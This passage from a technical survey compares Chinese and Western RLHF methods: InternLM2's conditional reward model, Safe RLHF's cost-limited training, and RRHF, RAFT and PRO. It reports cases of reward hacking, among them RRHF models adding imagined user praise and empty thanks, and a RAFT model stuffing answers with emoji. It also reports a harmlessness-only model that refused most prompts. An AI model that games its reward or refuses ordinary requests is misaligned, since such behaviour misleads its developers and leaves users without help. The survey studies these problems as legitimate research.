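Both methods improved both models, but the results by subject only partly support Hou and colleagues' conclusion that their reward model suited creative writing and was weak at mathematics and logic. PPO left the larger model's mathematics score almost unchanged, at 5.85 against 5.87, but raised its logic score by 0.60, more than the 0.47 gain in writing. In the smaller model, mathematics rose by 0.86 and logic fell by 0.12. The human judges had found little improvement in logic (20% to 16%), so the evidence on reasoning is mixed.

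PPO's overall lead of 0.07 over DPO is also fragile, because it depends on 92 logic questions. AlignBench averages mathematics and logic, averages the six language subjects, and gives the two results equal weight, so logic counts for a quarter of the total. The larger PPO model scored 0.42 higher than the DPO model on logic. If the two had tied there, DPO would have finished slightly ahead overall. The researchers expected PPO to do better because it learns from its own latest answers, but such a small lead is weak evidence for that.

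### How much of the gain was length

GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that this bias could affect AlignBench. Hou and colleagues accepted that length might explain part of their improvement in creative writing. The human comparison has a similar weakness, because the team had observed that annotators prefer longer answers.

The paper contains two errors about answer length. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it reports increases of 32.6% for DPO and 22.9% for PPO, but its token counts give 34.5% and 24.2%. It also states that all the trained models gave longer answers than the SFT model, but the smaller PPO model's answers were 7% shorter.

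The larger models' answers grew by a quarter to a third even though the team had balanced the reward data for length. Either some length bias remained or fuller answers were better, and the experiments can't show which because they didn't compare answers of similar length. The best evidence that RLHF did more than add words comes from the smaller PPO model, whose AlignBench score rose by 0.32 while its answers became shorter. It also beat the DPO model, whose answers were 80% longer.

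## Training for helpfulness and harmlessness when they conflict: InternLM2 and Safe RLHF

Zhipu's annotators made one overall choice between two answers, weighing helpfulness and safety together. This is hard when the two qualities favour different answers. In an example from Peking University's research, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed, well-organised reply is more helpful, and a refusal is more harmless. An annotator who can mark only one winner has to decide how much each quality counts, and other annotators may decide differently. The reward model then learns a mixture of their decisions, with a balance between helpfulness and safety that no one deliberately set.

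In October 2023, researchers at Peking University proposed training a separate model to score harm and limiting the average harm score. In March 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners used a single reward model, with a written instruction specifying which kind of preference to apply. The Shanghai team presented this as an alternative to Meta's method for Llama 2, which used two reward models and a fixed rule for switching between them.

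### Meta's two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and trained one reward model for each. The safety model agreed with the annotators on 64.5% of safety pairs, only slightly more than the helpfulness model's 62.8%. On helpfulness pairs, the safety model agreed with them 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%, so the safety model alone would have been a poor judge of helpfulness.

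PPO needs a single reward for each answer. Meta tagged prompts that seemed likely to draw unsafe answers. It used the safety score for answers to those prompts and for any other answer that scored below 0.15 on safety, and the helpfulness score for the rest. If two answers to an untagged prompt both score 0.9 on helpfulness, but one scores 0.14 on safety and the other 0.16, the first answer's reward comes from its safety score of 0.14 and the second's from its helpfulness score of 0.9.

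On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. Catching the rest depended on tagging the right prompts.

### InternLM2's single reward model

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) objected in *InternLM2 Technical Report* that extra reward models make training slower and more expensive. InternLM2 is a family of open models with up to 20 billion parameters, which Shanghai AI Laboratory built with SenseTime, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan. The team called its method conditional online RLHF, or COOL RLHF.

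The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, which can already follow instructions. The researchers therefore put a system prompt, a standing instruction that specifies which kind of preference applies, before each example. During PPO, they choose the prompt that suits the query's domain and add it to the reward model's input before it scores the answer. They don't give this prompt to the policy, value or reference models.

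The training data came to 2.4 million preference pairs, more than ten times Zhipu's total, and covered dialogue, articles, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and formatted output. Many of these pairs were easy. To keep the reward model from overfitting to them, Cai and colleagues used a focal ranking loss:

$$-\big(1 - 2\max(0,\ P - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)^{\gamma}\,\log P$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice, and $\gamma$ is 2. A pair predicted at 0.9 has a weight of 0.04, and one predicted at 0.6 has a weight of 0.64. Any pair that the reward model gets wrong has a weight of 1. Under the ordinary pairwise loss, the 0.6 pair would count about five times as much as the 0.9 pair. Under the focal loss, it counts about 78 times as much. The risk is that the loss also concentrates on annotators' mistakes, because mislabelled pairs look difficult too.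 The researchers did not test this loss on its own.

They also added a penalty that keeps each score $r$ between −5 and 5:

$$-0.02\,\big(\log(r+5) + \log(5-r)\big)$$

This penalty has little effect except near the ends of the range. Moving a score from 0 to 4 adds only about 0.02 to the loss, but the penalty grows without limit as the score approaches 5. Zhipu's penalty on squared scores has no such flat middle and pulls harder the further a score is from zero. Because the range was fixed, the InternLM2 team could repeatedly replace the reward model without retuning PPO, and did.

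### Three rounds of repairs

COOL RLHF ran PPO in three rounds and updated the reward model between them in two ways. The fast path dealt with reward hacking, which became easy to spot as PPO pushed the policy model towards high scores. The researchers built preference pairs from answers generated early and late in the round to teach the reward model to score each exploit lower. They report that 20 to 100 pairs were enough to suppress a given exploit, but they give no measurements. The fix also works only on exploits that somebody has noticed.

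The slow path was meant to improve the reward model in general. Professional annotators compared answers from the SFT model and from early and late PPO models, and the reward model learned from these comparisons to judge the better answers that newer models write. Because labelling was slow, each round used the labels available when it started. Bai and colleagues had worked this way at Anthropic, and Meta also gathered new comparisons every week, so the fast path was more distinctive.

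The PPO setup was fairly standard. All four models were the same size, and training covered about 200,000 queries in 400 iterations. The KL weight was 0.01, a fifth of the value that Fudan had found critical. The researchers set $\lambda$ in generalized advantage estimation to 0.99, which relies mostly on observed rewards, because larger values produced higher rewards. They also mixed in pre-training text, about half as much as the PPO data.

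The InternLM2 team left out two common safeguards, normalising the advantages and clipping the value model's loss. Training stayed stable anyway, which they credited partly to repairing the reward model between rounds. Fudan's PPO-max recipe included the clipping, but at least that step seems unnecessary when the reward model works well.

Cai and colleagues also tested how to initialise the value model, a choice that researchers at Fudan had found made little lasting difference. A value model copied from the reward model made larger errors at first than one copied from the SFT model. After about 20 iterations, its errors were consistently smaller and the policy model earned higher rewards. The team chose to copy the reward model, and trained the value model alone for 50 iterations before starting PPO. They judged success by the reward rather than the quality of the answers.

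### What changed after RLHF

The team released its chat models from before and after RLHF, which allows a direct comparison.

| Test | 7B, SFT | 7B, RLHF | 20B, SFT | 20B, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 6.9 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| CompassArena (win rate, %) | 14.1 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 31.4 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| AlignBench (out of 10) | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
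| IFEval (accuracy, %) | 48.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 42.2 |

In the first four tests, another language model judges the answers. For AlignBench the team used a judge called CritiqueLLM, so its AlignBench scores are not comparable with the ones GPT-4 gave ChatGLM. RLHF improved the results on all four tests, and the 20B model's AlpacaEval win rate nearly tripled. Part of the improvement may come from the length or style of the answers, since such judges are sensitive to both.

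IFEval uses simple rules instead of a judge to check whether answers to 541 prompts obey instructions such as using a certain keyword or writing in capitals. Both models got worse at this after RLHF, and the 20B model's 42.2% was the lowest score among the six models of similar size compared. Cai and colleagues describe InternLM2 as holding a leading position on IFEval, but they quote the SFT models' scores. Zhipu had similarly found that RLHF damaged ChatGLM's JSON output, perhaps because the reward model missed such small errors.

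RLHF had little effect on knowledge. The 20B model scored 66.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, both before and after RLHF, but its score on code tasks with very long inputs fell from 40.4 to 32.6.

The before-and-after comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the conditional prompts contributed. The team tested the prompts separately by training a 7B reward model on the same data with and without them. With the prompts, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 75.4% on summaries, from 69.2% to 75.8% on Reddit replies and from 72.1% to 77.2% on mathematics. It rose by about two points on two sets of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, but only from 72.5% to 73.2% on harmlessness pairs.

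So the prompts mainly helped the reward model distinguish between kinds of task, and helped least with the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Including any harmlessness comparisons in the data probably mattered more. UltraRM, an open reward model in the same comparison, matched InternLM2's reward model on one helpfulness set with 75.0%, but it chose the more harmless answer only 37.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

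### Safe RLHF's cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness, starting with how people labelled the data. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, among them violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

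The Peking University group had begun collecting labels of this kind for its BeaverTails dataset. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that the helpfulness score did not correlate significantly with the safety label, which supports measuring the two separately. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of such datasets, counts more than 300,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs in BeaverTails. Annotators had judged 55% of the answers harmless, and the auditors' classifier rated 19% of those unhelpful.

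Crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when Dai and colleagues asked about helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when asked for a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $r$. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels together train a cost model $c$, whose score rises with harm:

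$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_h)-c(x,y_s)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\ell_h\,c(x,y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\ell_s\,c(x,y_s)\big)$$

Here $y_h$ is the more harmful answer of the pair and $y_s$ the less harmful one. Each label $\ell$ is +1 if the crowdworkers marked that answer as harmful and −1 if they marked it as safe. The first term is the usual pairwise loss, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. The other two terms push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. This fixes the zero point, without which a limit on the cost would be arbitrary. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the answer is harmful.

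### How the multiplier sets the balance

Safe RLHF maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit $\tau$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as a condition on every single answer. Reinforcement learning could not easily enforce that, so they settled for the average. To solve the problem they turned the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\mu$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

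$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\mu \ge 0}\ \Big[-\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \mu\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - \tau\big)\Big]$$

Training alternates between the policy model and the multiplier. The policy model writes a batch of answers, and the reward and cost models score them. The algorithm keeps a moving average $\bar{c}$ of the cost and compares it with the limit. It then updates the multiplier by

$$\ln \mu_{\text{new}} = \ln \mu + \alpha\,\mu\,(\bar{c} - \tau)$$

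where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Working with the logarithm keeps $\mu$ positive. PPO then updates the policy model, giving the reward's advantages a weight of $1/(1+\mu)$ and subtracting the cost's advantages with a weight of $\mu/(1+\mu)$.

In the third round of training, the limit $\tau$ was −3, the step size $\alpha$ was 0.04 and $\mu$ started at 1, which weights reward and cost equally. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2. The logarithm of $\mu$ then rises by 0.08, $\mu$ becomes 1.08, and the cost's share of the weight rises from 50% to 52%. If the average cost is −5, the model is safer than required, so $\mu$ falls to 0.92 and training shifts towards helpfulness. These small changes add up as long as the average stays on one side of the limit.

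The strength of the KL penalty should not change with $\mu$, so Dai and colleagues subtracted half of the penalty from the reward and added the other half to the cost. After the weighting, the two halves always combine to the same total.

### Results over three rounds

Safe RLHF started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama 7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples. This model gave harmful answers to about half of the evaluation prompts. In each round, the researchers collected new comparisons, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO again. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke harmful answers from the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set. They tightened the cost limit from 0 in the first round to −3 in the later rounds.

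According to human raters, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The raters also compared the models in pairs, and the group used the results to compute Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The scores rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would beat Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

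These are big improvements on both qualities, but Alpaca-7B was a weak and unsafe model to begin with. According to *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Safe RLHF used the same adversarial prompts to measure both qualities. If so, the helpfulness result is little evidence of how well the model handles everyday requests.

Dai and colleagues made two comparisons to find out where the gain came from. In the first, they ran ordinary PPO on single overall preferences. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. In the second, they kept the reward and cost models but replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight on the cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Training with the extreme weights sacrificed one quality for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's comparisons.

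The comparison with fixed weights is more informative, because it isolates the effect of the multiplier. In theory, the best policy under the limit is also the best policy under some fixed weight, the one at which the multiplier would settle. Safe RLHF's advantage may then be that it finds this weight without seven training runs, or that changing the weight during training helps PPO reach a better policy. The experiment doesn't show which. Either would be useful to a developer who can't run many trainings to search for a weight.

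### What an average limit allows

Later Chinese work found a weakness in limiting the average cost of answers instead of the cost of every answer. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call it safety compensation, because extreme caution on one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

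The researchers, from ShanghaiTech, SenseTime and Washington State University, saw this happen when they applied Safe RLHF to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The average cost fell to −6.92, but 23% of the answers still had a cost above zero. Their alternative, RePO, counts every negative cost as zero, so a very safe answer gets no extra credit. Safe answers train the model only for helpfulness, while harmful answers also carry a penalty. With RePO, the share of answers with a cost above zero fell to 9%, and helpfulness rose slightly, whereas Safe RLHF had lowered it.

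The same cost model guided the training and graded the result, which favours any method that optimises its scores well. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated 69% of RePO's answers safe, compared with 46% for Safe RLHF. It also rated as safe only 51% of the answers from a Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B. Dai and colleagues' figure of 2.45% harmful answers therefore depends a good deal on the prompts and the judge.

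Li and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested Safe RLHF on Mistral-7B, which was already safer than Alpaca. The model's helpfulness score rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but its share of harmless answers fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. The researchers suspected that because the model already nearly met the limit on harm, the multiplier dropped quickly and harm had almost no weight in training.

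The algorithm is designed to do this. The average cost before training was −1.78, which meets a limit of zero but not the limit of −3 used in the later Safe RLHF rounds. If Li and colleagues kept the limit at zero, as their statement of the method suggests, the result reflects a badly chosen limit at least as much as a flaw in the multiplier. It also shows that the limit has to suit the starting model.

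Their own method, GAPO, replaces the limit with a search for a step that improves both qualities. To find one, it computes the direction in which each quality would improve fastest and rescales the two directions so that neither dominates. On the same test, it scored 7.48 for helpfulness, and 83.8% of its answers were harmless. Training for harmlessness alone gave 99.5% harmless answers, but that model refused most prompts and its helpfulness score fell to −7.21. These scores again come from the reward and cost models used in training, though GPT-4o also preferred GAPO to Safe RLHF.

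Meeting a limit on average over the training prompts also doesn't guarantee meeting it on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a method that does. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and requires every model used during training to meet the limits. Both start from Safe RLHF's formulation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies Safe RLHF's multiplier to models that also process images.

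### Cost, control and who decides

Nobody has compared InternLM2's method with Safe RLHF on the same starting model, so the choice between them depends on what each requires and allows. InternLM2's method takes less compute because PPO still needs only four models, whereas Meta's rule adds a fifth. Safe RLHF needs six, because the cost requires its own value model as well as a cost model. Safe RLHF also requires more annotation, since annotators label each answer for safety and rank every pair twice.

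With Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues could demand a safer model by moving the limit from 0 to −3, without changing the labels. InternLM2 has no equivalent setting. Its developers can choose which system prompt goes with each query, but the weight given to harmlessness within a single answer depends on the comparisons used to train the reward model. Changing that weight requires collecting new comparisons or reweighting the old ones.

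Even in Safe RLHF, the meaning of the limit depends largely on the people who wrote the labelling guidelines, since they decide where zero lies. One of the 14 categories of harm is controversial topics and politics, so a different view of what counts as harmful political discussion would produce a different cost model and change what the same limit means. Users have no say in either method. Li and colleagues offer a version of GAPO with adjustable weights for users' preferences, but each setting requires its own training run. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining by adjusting the balance while the model writes.

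DeepSeek later chose a design closer to Meta's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 preference pairs, and another for safety, trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled only as safe or unsafe. This safety model is simpler than a cost model, which also learns from rankings. Dai and colleagues had tried using a plain safety classifier as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm, though they tested it on a far smaller model than DeepSeek's.

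## Replacing PPO with ranking or selecting sampled answers

Researchers at Fudan, Zhipu, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peking University's safety group all kept PPO and fixed problems in the training around it. Between April and June 2023, before those groups published their methods, three other teams proposed training without PPO.

They argue that sampling and scoring answers are routine, and that supervised fine-tuning already makes a chosen text more likely. PPO adds the resource-intensive and fragile parts in between, mainly a value model and many settings to tune. If a simpler rule could use the scores to train the model, any laboratory that can run supervised fine-tuning could also train on preferences.

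### RRHF: ranking answers by their probability

The first of these rules came from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Tsinghua University in April 2023. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, collect several answers to each prompt before training begins. The answers can come from the model itself, from a stronger model such as ChatGPT, or from people. A reward model or a human then ranks them. The model in training gives each answer $y_i$ a score of its own, the average log-probability of its tokens:

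$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})$$

Dividing by the length $|y_i|$ matters because every extra token lowers the total, so long answers would otherwise look improbable whatever their quality. The ranking loss compares these scores with the rewards $r_i$:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\ p_i - p_j)$$

A pair of answers adds to the loss only if the model gives the worse answer a higher average log-probability. Suppose the answers ranked first, second and third have average log-probabilities of −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5. The second answer's is 0.3 higher than the first's, so that pair adds 0.3. The third answer's is the lowest, so the other two pairs add nothing and the total loss is 0.3. Training then raises the first answer's log-probability relative to the second's, and the loss reaches zero as soon as the order is right.

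A model could rank three answers correctly while assigning all of them low probability, so learning the right order doesn't guarantee good writing. RRHF therefore adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best answer, weighted equally with the ranking loss. When Yuan and colleagues gave the ranking loss 10 or 100 times as much weight, the results got worse.

The method needs no value model, because the answers to a prompt serve as baselines for one another. It also omits the reference model, on the argument that a KL penalty is unnecessary when a model learns from a fixed set of answers. Implementing the method adds about 30 lines of code to a fine-tuning program.

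Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's public data, starting from Alpaca-7B. For each prompt, they sampled four answers and added the two in the dataset. They used a public reward model to rank the answers and later to score the results. This model matched the human label on 68% of test pairs. Alpaca's score, where higher is better, was −1.18 before training and −1.03 after PPO. With RRHF, it was −0.96 using the best sampling method and −1.03 using another.

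Human judges compared the −1.03 version with PPO. It won 27 comparisons, tied 48 and lost 25, which puts the two methods level.

### What RRHF learns, and where it stops

Yuan and colleagues found that the trained model's average reward came close to the average reward of the best answer to each prompt in its training set. In the main Alpaca run, the best answers averaged −0.95 and the trained model scored −1.02. For Llama 7B, the figures were −1.27 and −1.34. RRHF's improvement thus comes from teaching a model to write in one attempt roughly what best-of-n finds by choosing among several, so the extra samples are generated for a single training run instead of for every reply.

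This also limits how well the trained model can perform. When the training set held only the dataset's own two answers, all three starting models scored −1.31 after training, regardless of how well they wrote before it.

To get better training answers, the researchers sampled new ones from the trained model and trained again. In a human comparison, the second-round model beat the first-round one 10 times, tied 90 times and never lost. Over three rounds, the model's reward rose from −1.02 to −0.94, but the reward for the best training answers rose much more, from −0.95 to −0.65. Part of the gap probably comes from reward hacking. Models trained on their own new answers often added an imaginary next turn in which the user praised them for being harmless and helpful. The researchers cut this text before grading the final models but not before scoring the training answers.

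Sampling continuously during training made this worse. The reward jumped to 0.34, and the model produced friendly, empty strings of thanks. With a KL penalty weighted at 0.01, the model gave sensible answers again and scored −0.86, the best credible result in the study. But the penalty also brought back the reference model and added another setting to tune, so RRHF lost some of the simplicity it has with fixed samples. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that this was contrary to their original intention.

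A side experiment on film reviews shows how such failures can escape notice. Without a KL penalty, a small model earned a nearly perfect score for positive sentiment by ending different reviews with the same sentence of praise. The perplexity of its text under GPT-2 was no different from that of RRHF's ordinary runs, so perplexity, one of the warning signs that Fudan recommended a few months later, did not reveal the problem.

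The team also used RRHF to build an assistant called Wombat. ChatGPT replaced the reward model and scored five answers to each of Alpaca's prompts for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety. ChatGPT had written two of the five. Training took four hours on eight processors. On 80 test questions, Wombat's total score was 612, compared with 574 for an Alpaca model trained only to imitate ChatGPT's answers, so ranking added to what the model gained from imitation. ChatGPT still beat Wombat by 669 to 548. No human preferences entered this training directly, so Wombat's results support the ranking loss more than they support learning from human feedback.

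### RAFT: keeping the best answer and repeating

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, proposed an even simpler rule in the same month. They worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and one of the two lead authors was also at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In each round, the current model writes $K$ answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and a reward model scores them. The current model is fine-tuned on only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, then writes the answers for the next round. The rounds continue until the reward stops rising.

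These steps can run one after another, so only one model has to be in memory at a time. The language model generates and saves all its answers, the reward model is loaded to score them, and the language model is then reloaded for fine-tuning. PPO can't separate the steps this way because it needs all its models for every batch. On Dong and colleagues' eight processors, PPO ran out of memory with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. RAFT could have used a 13-billion-parameter one, but the researchers chose a less accurate 3-billion-parameter model so that both methods could run.

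RAFT uses only the order of the scores within each prompt, so it is unaffected by the score differences between prompts that Zhipu later corrected with reference answers. When Dong and colleagues added noise to the rewards, PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward, but RAFT's results changed little.

Repeating the rounds matters because sampling more answers in one round brings diminishing returns, while improving the model gives the next round better answers to select from. The maximum gain from best-of-$K$ over a single answer grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, so going from 8 samples to 32 raises it by only 29%. In one set of runs, the final reward was 2.18 with 8 samples, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32.

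For the main comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 7B on the preferred answers in Anthropic's data, which gave an average reward of 0.77. PPO raised this to 2.08, and RAFT, with 32 samples per prompt, raised it to 2.29. RAFT also remained slightly better than PPO at predicting the answers people had preferred. RAFT took about 7 hours, compared with 8.7 for the fastest PPO run.

Human judges preferred RAFT's answers to those of a PPO model with a KL weight of 0.1 on 66 of 100 prompts, and preferred the PPO model's on 14. Against a PPO model with a weight of 0.05, RAFT won 44 and lost 32, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 clearly favoured RAFT over both PPO models, by 65 to 32 and 69 to 28. RAFT's answers were more than a fifth longer than either PPO model's, which may have helped it with both the human judges and GPT-4.

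Dong and colleagues argued that RAFT makes reward hacking easier to catch, because the selected answers are an ordinary dataset that someone can read. In an early run, their reward model gave higher scores to answers with emoji and hash signs, and the language model soon used them throughout its answers. The researchers noticed that the selected answers were becoming less varied, and they cleaned or deleted the ones with these symbols.

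Selection does not prevent overoptimization, though. When researchers trained with a very small reward model and tracked quality with a larger one, RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO and then declined significantly. They recommend stopping training early.

### PRO: learning from a whole ranking

In June 2023, a team from Peking University and Alibaba objected that earlier methods wasted information by breaking rankings into pairs. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, score answers by average log-probability, as RRHF does, but compare each one with all the answers below it. With the answers numbered from best to worst, the loss is

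$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{p_i}}$$

The first term trains the model to pick the best answer out of all $n$. The second trains it to pick the best of the rest, and so on down the list. With two answers, this is the usual pairwise loss of a reward model.

For the three answers in the RRHF example, PRO's loss is 1.57. If training swaps the first two log-probabilities, which puts the answers in the right order, RRHF's ranking loss falls to zero but PRO's loss falls only to 1.38. PRO therefore keeps widening the gaps between answers that are already in order. That can be harmful if two answers are almost equally good, so Song and colleagues scale each comparison by the difference in reward-model scores. They also add the fine-tuning loss on the best answer.

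They trained Llama 7B on Anthropic's data, first on the original pairs of answers and then on lists of three that included an extra answer from Alpaca or ChatGPT. One reward model ranked the lists, and a different one graded the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The main RRHF and RAFT scores lacked this safeguard.

| Training method | Original pairs | Lists with an Alpaca answer | Lists with a ChatGPT answer |
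|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best answer | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

PRO scored highest on the original pairs and on the ChatGPT lists, but DPO beat it on the Alpaca lists. Song and colleagues emphasise that PRO's score of 67.97 nearly matches ChatGPT's own 68.48. Most of the improvement comes from having ChatGPT's answers to learn from, since plain fine-tuning on the best answer gained 15 points and PRO added another four points.

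Using the whole ranking, the idea the method is named after, improved the scores very little. When the researchers kept only the first term, which compares the best answer with all the others, the score fell from 58.72 to 58.11 on the Alpaca lists and from 67.97 to 67.75 on the ChatGPT lists.

Human judges compared answers from PRO, trained on the original pairs, with the preferred answers in the dataset. PRO won 22.5% of the comparisons, lost 21.25% and tied the rest. This is a draw, although Song and colleagues read it as support for PRO. They did not ask people to compare PRO with RLHF.

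### Whether bad answers are worth keeping

RAFT keeps only the best of every 32 answers, while RRHF and PRO also use the worse ones as examples of what to avoid. Yuan and colleagues tested the difference by removing RRHF's ranking loss, which left only fine-tuning on the best answer. The reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14, which erased most of the improvement over the untrained model's −1.18.

Google researchers made a fuller comparison in May 2023. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled eight summaries of each post and used the best one for fine-tuning, or else formed pairs and trained with the loss

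$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

plus a fine-tuning term. Unlike RRHF's loss, this one demands a margin $\delta$ between the better and the worse summary. A ranking model preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 65% of the time, and preferred SLiC-HF's 86% of the time. When people chose among four summaries of each of 100 posts, they picked SLiC-HF's 73% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 5%. SLiC-HF's summaries were a third longer, but they also rated better at similar lengths.

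Both experiments selected answers only once, however, whereas RAFT repeats the selection. Two years later, RAFT's lead authors tested it on mathematics, where a program could check the answers. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with four sampled answers per problem. RAFT reached an average accuracy of 52.3% and PPO 52.5%. On a smaller Llama model, RAFT reached 25.9% and PPO 26.9%. Selecting correct answers therefore worked almost as well as PPO when the reward was hard to exploit.

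Adding PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT raised the Qwen result to 56.1%. This version learned faster than GRPO at first, but its answers quickly became less varied, and GRPO, which also trains on wrong answers, eventually overtook it. Xiong and colleagues concluded that wrong answers help keep a model exploring, but wrong answers can also do harm. In the team's experiments with plain policy-gradient training, the largest improvement came from dropping the problems on which every sampled answer was wrong.

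### How good the PPO baselines were

All three Chinese papers claim to match or beat PPO, so their results depend on how well each team ran PPO. Yuan and colleagues took their PPO settings from a software library's example for a different model. Dong and colleagues tuned the KL weight and the learning rate, but because of memory limits they trained only small add-on weights with PPO, while they trained the whole model with RAFT.

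PRO's RLHF baseline is the weakest. On the original pairs, it improved on supervised fine-tuning by a tenth of a point but scored slightly lower on harmlessness. A month later, Fudan's PPO-max greatly improved the same base model's harmlessness with Anthropic's data. Although the measures differ, PRO's RLHF run evidently learned little. Its poor score supports the complaint that PPO is hard to get working, but it is little evidence that PRO would beat a PPO run that worked.

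Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF with a more credible PPO baseline, the summaries OpenAI had published from its own PPO model, because they considered PPO too hard to reproduce well. People preferred SLiC-HF's summaries by 66% to 34%, although its model had 770 million parameters and OpenAI's had 6 billion. The advantage shrank to 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant, when SLiC-HF used an ordinary reward model instead of one that compares two summaries directly. At similar summary lengths, SLiC-HF and PPO did about equally well. This is good evidence that ranking can match well-implemented PPO, but only on short summaries.

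The main Chinese experiments were also limited to models of about 7 billion parameters and a single dialogue dataset. The main scores for RRHF and RAFT came from the same reward model that had chosen their training answers, so a method could score higher by learning that model's errors. PPO had the same advantage, which makes the comparison fair in that respect, but higher scores do not show that the answers were better.

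The claims that these methods are simpler and need less memory are more reliable, because any group could check that RRHF fits into a fine-tuning program or that RAFT loads one model at a time. But RAFT has to generate up to 32 answers per prompt in every round, and RRHF needs more memory per prompt because it processes several answers together. Later studies tested more carefully whether training on fixed answers can match PPO's continuous sampling.

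### Where the three stand beside DPO, SLiC-HF and LiPO

RRHF and RAFT appeared about a month before SLiC-HF and DPO, so Chinese researchers were among the first to publish such substitutes for PPO in chat models. The underlying techniques were older. Yuan and colleagues adapted RRHF's ranking loss from BRIO, a 2022 method for summarising text, and Google published the original SLiC, also for text generation, the same year. RAFT repeatedly applies best-of-n sampling and trains the model on the selected answers. Many researchers now call this rejection sampling fine-tuning, and Meta used it alongside PPO for Llama 2.

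| Method | Published | Answers used in the main version | Treatment of worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | April 2023 | Sampled once, plus the dataset's | Ranks them below better ones |
| RAFT | April 2023 | Sampled again in every round | Discards them |
| SLiC-HF | May 2023 | Sampled once, or existing pairs | Keeps them a set margin below |
| DPO | May 2023 | Existing pairs | Lowers them relative to the reference model |
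| PRO | June 2023 | The dataset's, plus other models' | Ranks the whole list |

DPO has the firmest theoretical basis of these methods. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise

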